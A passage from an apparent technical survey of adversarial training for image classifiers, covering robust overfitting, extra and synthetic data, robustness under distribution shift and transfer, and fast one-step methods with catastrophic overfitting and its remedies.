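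The gap can also grow during training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training makes a network more robust on its training images but less robust on test images. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, long training rarely harms test accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at the best point in training and at the end. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers.

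| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This is probably the clearest evidence that robustness near the training images is distinct from robustness elsewhere, since the first rises while the second falls within a single training run. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that lose their protection between the run's best point and its end. The network still classifies the clean versions of these images correctly but misclassifies the attacked versions, which is the definition of a blind spot. The paper's explanation is that the network has learned the right features but has also memorised noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit.

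The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point and got within 0.2 percentage points of the best robust accuracy reached during training. Stopping early also brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement. Several standard treatments for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and masking out part of each image, did no better than early stopping when used on their own. Larger networks reached a higher best robust accuracy, but it still declined with further training.

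Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that on CIFAR-10 it is severe at large attack budgets and much milder at 2/255. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) proved a bound on the generalisation error that grows with both the budget and the number of training steps. The proof covers only convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

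### Whether more data fills the gaps

If thin coverage is the problem, more data should help. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that the extra data don't need labels. In the two-class problem of Schmidt and colleagues, a learner can train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label many others, and then learn a robust classifier from all of them. The learner still needs about as many examples in total, but only as many human labels as ordinary learning requires. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached much the same result.

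The method also worked on real images. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy reached 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. On SVHN, using true labels for the extra images instead of guessed ones added at most one point. Rice and colleagues found that combining extra unlabelled data with early stopping was the only treatment that clearly beat early stopping alone.

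Researchers now train on far more images by generating them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains on up to 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and uses 4 million for ImageNet. With synthetic data and a much larger network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen to 73.71%, and AdvXL reached 71.0% on ImageNet with web images. The conclusion that adversarial training can't scale to complex data was therefore too strong.

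The CIFAR-10 record also shows where the geometric argument goes wrong. The record network trained on at most 10,000 times as many images as the one Zhang and colleagues tested. An increase of that size would bring the nearest training image only about 0.3% closer if images varied in 3,072 independent ways, but about 37% closer if they varied in 20. Robust accuracy rose by about 30 points, partly because the network was larger. This suggests that either natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels or robustness reaches well beyond the nearest examples. The synthetic images strengthen this argument, because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 can produce them without any new photographs.

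A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, because progress has needed enormous amounts of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust generalisation as a persistent challenge, and cites a proof that guarantees for it must get worse as dimension increases unless the data have additional structure. Natural images surely have such structure, but nobody has described it precisely enough to say how much data would be enough.

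Higher averages also don't show how much protection images in sparse regions gained. Generators and web collections mostly produce more of what is already common, so typical test images may have gained most of the protection and unusual ones very little. Repeating the distance experiment on the newest networks would settle this, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest substitute is to attack images from a new source. On those images, a network that is robust only near its training data should lose much more robustness than accuracy.

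## The case that protection extends beyond the training data

An image far from every training image can still be protected if the network has learned, in general, which changes to ignore. Many researchers think adversarial training teaches this. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that training on worst-case changes makes a network's decision boundaries smoother and less sensitive to shifts in the input. This should help the network on data from a different source.

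Most of the favourable evidence concerns clean accuracy on new kinds of image, whereas the blind-spot argument is about robust accuracy.

### Small changes and shifted datasets

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) formalized this intuition as a theorem in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (OOD means out-of-distribution). They measure how far a dataset has shifted by the Wasserstein distance W∞. Each original image is paired with one from the shifted collection, and the pairing is chosen to make the largest gap between paired images as small as possible. W∞ is the size of that gap. If a new camera changes every pixel value by at most 3/255, W∞ between the old and new pictures is at most 3/255.

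Let f(x) be the network's loss on an image x, and P₀ the distribution that the training images come from. Yi and colleagues prove that

the highest average loss on any distribution within W∞ distance r of P₀ = the average over x from P₀ of [ max over changes δ of size at most r of f(x + δ) ].

The right-hand side is the worst-case loss that adversarial training is meant to lower. To see why the two sides are equal, suppose an attacker moves every image to its worst point within r. The moved images form a distribution within distance r of the original one, so the worst shift raises the loss at least as much as the attacker does. Conversely, every image in a shifted distribution is paired with an original image at most r away, so its loss can't exceed the worst loss the attacker could cause around that original.

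Robust accuracy limits how much a small distribution shift can reduce accuracy. Suppose a network has 70% robust accuracy at 8/255 and the attack missed no adversarial examples. After any shift that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 and leaves the labels correct, the network still classifies at least 70% of the images correctly. If the shift moves pixel values by at most 3/255, the network also has at least 70% robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of 5/255, because the two changes together stay within 8/255.

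### What the theorem assumes

The equation averages over all images of the original kind, but a network trains on only n of them. Yi and colleagues therefore add a term for the missing images. Suppose that moving the training images by up to 2r changes the loss by at most η on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − q, the highest average loss under a shift of up to r differs from the ordinary training loss by at most

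η + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/q) ] / n ).

Here d is the number of input values per image, M is the largest possible loss, and D is the largest ℓ1 distance between two images. The proof divides the space of images into cells of width r. A shifted image can be r away from its original, which can be another r away from a training image in the same cell, so the network has to resist changes of up to 2r. The square root measures how poorly the training images represent the cells. The formula doesn't include network size, which is unusual for a bound of this kind and useful for large networks.

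For a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, r is 4/255. If D, the distance between an all-black and an all-white image, is 3,072, the square-root term falls below 1 only when n has about 95 million digits. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the bound guarantees nothing. Almost every cell is empty, which is the blind-spot problem again. Measuring robust accuracy on test images avoids this problem because the equation itself doesn't involve cells.

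The bound requires only that the images lie in a bounded region and that the loss is bounded and changes smoothly with the image. Yi and colleagues need much stronger conditions to prove that adversarial training will find a robust network. They assume that training can't get stuck short of the best solution, and that the loss around each image has a single peak within the budget. The second assumption conflicts with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose PGD restarts ended at many different points.

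### How far the guarantee reaches

Brightening an image by a tenth of the pixel range moves every value by about 25/255, far outside an ImageNet budget of 4/255. Pairing the brightened images with different originals doesn't bring them all within the budget, because the average brightness of the whole collection has risen by about 25/255 (ignoring values that were already close to white), and it could rise by at most 4/255 if every pair were within the budget. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a change that most people would consider minor. Yi and colleagues also exclude larger shifts such as ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

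The theorem also has a version for the distance W₂, which averages the squared gaps and so allows a few images to move a long way. This version requires the network to resist changes of size 2r/η, which is 20 times the shift r when η is 0.1. As η approaches zero, the region in which the network must be robust grows until it contains every image, and only a network that gives almost the same output everywhere could meet the condition.

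The theorem limits the damage from the worst shift of a given size, but it doesn't imply that adversarial training beats ordinary training on any particular shift. An ordinarily trained network may do better on a shift that nobody chose to be harmful.

### Testing on an unseen domain

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested much larger shifts. Each of their datasets contains the same classes in several domains, or styles and sources of image. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained a ResNet-50 on all but one domain and tested it on the remaining one without further training. The network started from ordinary ImageNet weights and trained on equal parts clean and attacked images, with a five-step attack at 2/255.

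The table gives the results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. TerraIncognita has pictures from wildlife cameras at different locations. CAMELYON17 has tissue images from different hospitals, and the task is to tell whether they contain a tumour.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, clean, unseen domain | Robust network, clean, training domains | Robust network, clean, unseen domain | Robust accuracy, training domains | Robust accuracy, unseen domain |
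|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 92.8% | 75.3% | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 72.0% | 52.2% | 52.3% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 79.7% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 71.6% | 27.5% | 52.9% | 4.0% |
| CAMELYON17 | 93.6% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on the unseen domain in every case, by 2 points on the tissue images and almost 17 on the wildlife images. This is evidence that robust networks are not generally more accurate on new data.

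The results for robust accuracy are more encouraging. On the unseen domains of PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, the robust networks kept between 65% and 80% of the robust accuracy they had on the training domains. Most of this is a gain over ordinary networks, which had almost no robust accuracy on any domain. Much of the loss came from lower clean accuracy. Of the PACS images that the network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 82% correctly under attack on the training domains and 75% on the unseen one. The corresponding figures for OfficeHome and VLCS also fell by less than eight points.

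TerraIncognita is the exception, as only about 14% of the correctly classified images from the new location withstood the attack, down from 74%.

The hospital case fits the blind-spot argument better than the other three cases. At the new hospital, clean accuracy fell by only 4 points but robust accuracy fell by 22, so a hospital that checked only clean accuracy would notice little wrong. Training with TRADES instead gave 67.6% robust accuracy and 90.5% clean accuracy at the new hospital. On all five datasets, TRADES was more robust than the simpler method on both the training domains and the unseen one, so improving robustness seems worthwhile even when the images will later change.

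Alhamoud and colleagues tried to predict how much robustness would carry over, using the Fréchet inception distance, the measure of similarity that Bartoldson and colleagues used for generated images. They trained on three PACS domains and measured certified robustness on the fourth. Photographs were the least similar to the other domains, at a distance of 34.3, yet robustness carried over to them best. For sideways shifts of the image, the average shift that the network provably withstood was even slightly larger on photographs than on the training domains.

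Four domains are enough to show that similarity can mislead, but not that it's useless. Photographs may also be a special case. If these networks started from ImageNet weights, as those in the main experiment did, they had already learned from more than a million photographs.

### Clean accuracy on corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C contains images with fifteen kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions aren't designed to fool a network, so the usual measure is plain accuracy. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that this accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget used in training. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, while the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly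 worse than no adversarial training. With larger budgets, the loss of clean accuracy cancels the benefit.

The choice of perturbation budget helps explain an earlier disagreement. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published robust networks without adjusting the budget. The network that best resists attacks is therefore usually not the best choice for images degraded by bad weather or camera noise.

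The budget doesn't explain everything, as results for networks trained with ℓ2 attacks show. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% |
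| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% |
| Average of all fifteen | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% |

About two thirds of the average gain at a budget of 0.1 comes from the three noise corruptions. Accuracy under fog and reduced contrast falls at every budget. Yi and colleagues saw the same failures with a budget of 2/255, where accuracy at the highest severity fell from 67.0% to 41.0% under fog and from 36.8% to 16.1% under reduced contrast. They suspect that these corruptions narrow the range of pixel values, so that a fixed budget becomes large relative to that range. If so, a small enough budget should do no harm, but the smallest one Kireev and colleagues tried still lowered accuracy somewhat.

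The gains on noise are surprising because the corruptions are much larger than the training budget of 0.1. Slight defocus, the mildest in the set, has an average ℓ2 length of 0.43, and brightness changes range from 2.3 to 13. Kireev and colleagues suggest that a network that resists a tiny worst-case change also resists much larger changes that aren't aimed at it. Linear classifiers support this, since an aimed change can have the same effect on one as a random change 55 times as long. By that ratio, an aimed change of length 0.1 matches random noise of length 5.5, close to the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The argument doesn't apply to fog and reduced contrast, which aren't random because they push large areas of the picture in the same direction.

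The evidence on ImageNet conflicts. Yi and colleagues report that ℓ2 adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption test, from 15.0% to 36.3%. Ordinary ResNets usually score at least twice that starting figure, so much of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Kireev and colleagues used 100 of the ImageNet classes and tuned the budget, but accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Their network did no better than an ordinary one on ImageNet-R, and slightly worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs.

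Other methods protect better against common image corruptions than adversarial training does. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly edited copies of each image, reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in its stronger form. Adding ℓ2 adversarial training raised that to 89.0%, so the two can work together, but adversarial training contributes little.

More recently, Wang and colleagues reported that standard adversarial training reached 75.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption severity, and that a version of their *Generalist++* method reached 77.76%.

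### Bird recordings from new places

Natural shifts are a better test than artificial fog, and Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested a large one in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained two networks to recognise bird species from recordings that focus on a single bird, then tested them on continuous recordings from microphones left outdoors, with wind, other noise and overlapping calls. The input to each network was a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time. One network was a ConvNeXt, and the other used the same convolutional layers but compared each recording with learned examples of every species.

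Adversarial training raised the mean score over seven locations from 0.38 to 0.41 for the ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other network, where 1 is a perfect score. The gains were largest at a noisy site in Peru, where the scores rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32, and there was almost no gain at a location where the ordinary networks already scored 0.68. Gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, but the rank correlation was only 0.43 across seven locations, so this pattern could easily be chance.

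These scores are for unattacked recordings. The same networks, trained with a budget of 0.1, kept less than 1% of their performance under a ten-step attack at half that budget. A network can therefore gain clean accuracy on new data while having little robust accuracy on that data. Heinrich and colleagues used a one-step attack in training and also perturbed the network's weights, and the weight perturbation alone may have produced some of the improvement.

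### When adversarial training favours the wrong feature

Adversarial training seems to help on some distribution shifts and hurt on others partly because it affects which features a network uses. If most training pictures of water birds show water in the background, a network can learn to recognise the bird, which is the right feature, or the water, which is misleading when a water bird stands on land. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out which of these features an attack favours in a simple linear model.

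As a rough illustration, suppose the bird contributes a signal of 1 towards the correct class, and the background contributes a signal of the same size that points towards that class in 75% of training images and away from it in the rest. The background's average signal is then 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from both, which removes 10% of the bird's signal but 20% of the background's. Training on the attacked images therefore shifts the network towards relying on the bird.

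If the background is instead twice as strong and right 95% of the time, its average signal is 1.8. The attack then removes less than 6% of the background's signal but still removes 10% of the bird's, so training shifts the network towards the background. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their analysis, where ℓ∞ attacks helped when the misleading correlation was moderate, but helped with a very strong correlation only if the right feature was easier to learn. To keep the mathematics tractable, the analysis takes all its attacks from one fixed classifier. Experiments with standard adversarial training agreed with the analysis, but only on artificial data, so it is a plausible but untested explanation for the mixed results on real images.

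### Robust features on new tasks

Engineers often use transfer learning to adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a new task, retraining some or all of it on a smaller dataset. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on twelve such tasks. It measured clean accuracy after retraining, not robust accuracy.

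When only a new final layer was trained and the network's features were kept fixed, the robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard networks on all twelve tasks. The mean gain was about 5 points, but much of it came from CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5%, and CIFAR-100, where it rose from 60.1% to 81.2%. The mean gain on the other ten tasks was under 3 points. When the whole network was retrained, the mean gain over all twelve tasks was less than one point.

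These gains appeared even though the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself. Salman and colleagues think that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer. Among networks with the same high budget, those with better ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other tasks. Image detail may explain the difference, because enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over many new ones, so a network that ignores fine changes loses little. After Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels, transfer accuracy varied with the budget in much the same way across tasks.

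These results are compatible with those of Alhamoud and colleagues, whose robust networks lost clean accuracy on unseen domains. Salman and colleagues retrained on labelled images from the new task, which fits the final layer to the useful features, whereas a network applied to an unseen domain isn't retrained. A robust network is therefore a reasonable starting point when labelled data are available for the new task, but riskier when they aren't.

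Robust accuracy may also transfer to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that networks that were easy to attack on ImageNet were usually easy to attack on new tasks too, when only the final layer was retrained. For one network, an attack cut accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% on the new tasks. The study compared pretraining methods, not levels of adversarial training, but it suggests that much of a network's robustness, or weakness, transfers to new tasks with its fixed features.

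## Whether cheap attacks during training give real protection

One-step attacks account for much of the reduction in computation that makes adversarial training look practical. Free adversarial training takes a single attack step per pass, and AdvXL uses one-step attacks until its stronger final stage. But a network can learn to defeat the one-step attack without becoming harder to fool by other means. How likely this is depends heavily on the perturbation budget.

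### The first attempt on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on 50 machines, and replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions. Their attack took one step towards the class that the network thought least likely, y_LL:

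x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y_LL)).

The researchers drew a new perturbation budget for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained with one fixed budget became robust only to changes of that size. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting network and of one trained without adversarial examples.

| Attack at test time | Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
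| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step | 4/255 | 27.2% | 74.0% |
| One step | 16/255 | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 5 steps | 4/255 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 20 steps | 16/255 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training gave nearly complete protection against one-step attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than a percentage point, but under multi-step attacks the network was hardly better than an ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, without success, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They had mixed clean and attacked images in batches with ordinary batch normalisation, which Xie and Yuille later found to be very harmful at this budget, so this may also explain the failure.

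When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM, which uses the correct label to compute its change, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255, so the attack apparently helped it. They called this label leaking. A single step based on the correct label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and the network can learn to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared when the attack aimed at the least likely class or took several steps. But the network in the table was trained on least-likely-class attacks and still failed against multi-step ones, so label leaking can't be the only problem.

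### Gradient masking and borrowed attacks

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that one-step training can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can become so curved around each image that the gradient points in an unhelpful direction and the attack produces only weak changes. The second outcome is called gradient masking, and one-step training encourages it because masking lowers the training loss.

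They tested the Inception v3 network from the earlier work with a budget of 16/256. The one-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%. When they used half the budget on a random step and then followed the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack that followed the gradient for both steps gave 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient step. Changes computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%, also higher than the one-step attack computed on the network itself.

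Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, creates some of the attacked images using other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. The new network's weights have no influence on these attacks, so it can't lower its loss by weakening them. The method can take less computation than ordinary one-step training, because engineers can compute these attacks in advance.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, against a set of attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in training. The worst error rate over these attacks was 44.4% without adversarial training, 34.5% with one-step training and 27.0% with borrowed attacks. Training with borrowed attacks raised clean error only from 19.6% to 20.2%, but it left the networks about as vulnerable to multi-step attacks computed on their own weights. It therefore helps against an attacker who can't see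 the network, who is much weaker than the attacker AutoAttack represents.

### Fast adversarial training

After these results, most researchers considered one-step training a dead end. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revived it with a small change to the attack:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute one gradient there and move each value by 1.25ε in the direction that raises the loss.
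3. Cut the total change back to the range from −ε to ε, and train on the result.

Tramèr and colleagues had also tried training with a random first step, but theirs moved every input value up or down by the same amount, and their gradient step was shorter. Wong and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, using ten runs of each. The earlier method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The newer one, with a gradient step of ε, averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

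On CIFAR-10, the outcome depended sharply on the training attack's starting point and step size. Each run trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which took about 12 minutes on one GPU. The test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
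| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

A shorter run reached 45% in about six minutes. The original PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, but one-step attacks explain little of that difference. Wong and colleagues also used a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which greatly reduces the epochs needed. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD took 17.5 minutes to pass 45%, so the one-step attack made training about 2.8 times as fast. In 69 minutes, PGD reached 50.7%, 4.6 points above the best one-step result.

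On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four GPUs, starting with small images and finishing with large ones. It reached 60.9% clean and 43.4% robust accuracy with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and 55.5% and 30.2% with a budget of 4/255. Free adversarial training took 52 hours to reach almost the same robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was 3.5 to 5 percentage points higher.

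One-step training can give real protection, as Wong and colleagues showed for very small MNIST networks. They computed exactly what percentage of test images no allowed change could affect. At a budget of 0.1, the figure was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. For these images, this ruled out the reasonable suspicion, after the earlier failures, that a stronger attack would succeed. Nobody could do the same calculation for a network large enough for CIFAR-10.

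### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the failure that produced the zeros in the CIFAR-10 table. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. For about 23 epochs, accuracy under FGSM stayed close to accuracy under PGD. Then, within one epoch, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

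An engineer who watched only the training loss would mistake catastrophic overfitting for a sudden improvement. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues also saw near-perfect resistance to the training attack and none to stronger ones, and label leaking may have been an early case of the same failure. Robust overfitting is a separate problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* points out that it sets in gradually. It also leaves the training images protected, whereas catastrophic overfitting removes the protection from them too.

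The leading explanation is that the loss stops being close to linear around each image. FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the loss is linear within the budget, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the epoch of the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

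Networks start out with high alignment, which is why one-step training works at first. A newly initialised ResNet-18 has an alignment of about 0.85. To see how alignment is lost, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters, and it also collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that caused the loss in deep networks, so the cause there is less clear.

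### How a full step can miss the worst point

A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel value, by at most 8/255. Let δ be the increase in units of 1/255, and let the loss for δ between 0 and 8 be

L(δ) = 0.2 + 0.8δ − 0.1δ².

Suppose also that lowering the pixel value only makes the loss smaller.

| Increase δ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
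| Loss | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the correct class | 82% | 25% | 17% | 25% | 82% |

At δ = 0 the slope is 0.8, so FGSM raises the pixel value by the full 8. The loss there is 0.2, the same as before the attack, because the step passes over the hump. If the loss were linear, it would be 6.6. PGD with steps of 2 goes to 2 and then to 4, where the slope is zero and the loss is highest. A network that trains on the FGSM image has almost no error to correct, so its training does not flatten the hump.

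Larger budgets make this more likely because the error of the straight-line prediction grows with the square of the step. In this example the error is 0.1δ², which is 0.4 for a step of 2 and 6.4 for a step of 8. With a budget of 2 or 4, one full step would have landed on the worst allowed point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same effect of budget size on CIFAR-10, where plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. The random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. At 16/255, free adversarial training also collapsed, as did most runs with a two-step attack.

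Real networks seem to develop humps of this kind. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that had collapsed while training at 8/255, using FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy fell sharply for a step of 2/255 but was high for a step of 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, and it resembles the problem that led Kurakin and colleagues to vary their budgets.

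Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes the final change shorter. Cutting the change back to the budget leaves a typical change per value of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. When they trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no randomness, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start, with both runs stopped early. In the example, a step of 7 gives a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.2, which is enough for the network to learn from. Wong and colleagues had thought the random start worked by giving the network more varied attacks. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training in which every value had to change by exactly the full budget, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so changes of intermediate size aren't essential.

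### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to check PGD accuracy on one small batch after every epoch and stop training when that accuracy collapses. This takes almost no computation, but the run may end too soon. When Wong and colleagues used it with plain FGSM training, the model kept 38.9% robust accuracy but reached only 71.1% clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead added a penalty for losing local linearity. Their method, GradAlign, adds to the training loss a multiple of

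1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ),

where η is a random change within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, one-step training with this penalty had 28.9% robust accuracy, compared with zero for the random start and 33.2% for ten-step PGD. Since the penalty directly restores alignment and the collapse then doesn't happen, this is good evidence that lost linearity is part of the cause and not just a symptom. The drawback is that the program has to differentiate through a gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM.

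Adding noise can have much of the same effect with less computation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that aligning the network's class scores, rather than its gradients as GradAlign does, halved the training time and gave better results. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the noise, which they added to the image itself. N-FGSM, also from 2022, starts from noise larger than the budget and doesn't clip the result, so the training images can fall outside it.

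Teymourian and colleagues draw a different step size for each pixel value, between zero and a maximum. During training, they lower the maximum when the gradient at the attacked image stops agreeing with the gradient that produced the attack. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. They report that the same settings prevented collapse on all their datasets and networks, which matters because a method that needs many trial runs is no longer fast.

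### The best results so far

Comparisons between these methods used to be unreliable because every group trained different networks for different lengths of time. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all the same way, using small ResNets, 100 epochs and no extra data. For each run they kept the version with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a method that collapses late in training can still get a fair score.

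The highest scores under that protocol come from a later method, introduced in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) and based on a closer look at the collapse. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of them. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. About 70% or more of the robustness disappeared along this path, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing it did almost nothing to pull the weights back.

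This fits the account based on local linearity, because a one-step attack that has stopped working can't raise the training loss. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The underlying training method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and training time on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. LIET, from 2025, removes label information from the attack's starting point. NuAT penalises output differences similarly to Pan's method.

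| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |
| Random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 minutes |
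| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |

GradAlign is now much less attractive because it takes 80% as long as multi-step training, and N-FGSM nearly matches it on CIFAR-10 in a third of the time. LIET comes within half a point of multi-step training on all three datasets in less than half the time. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but among the worst on the other two datasets, which shows that settings that work on one dataset can fail on others.

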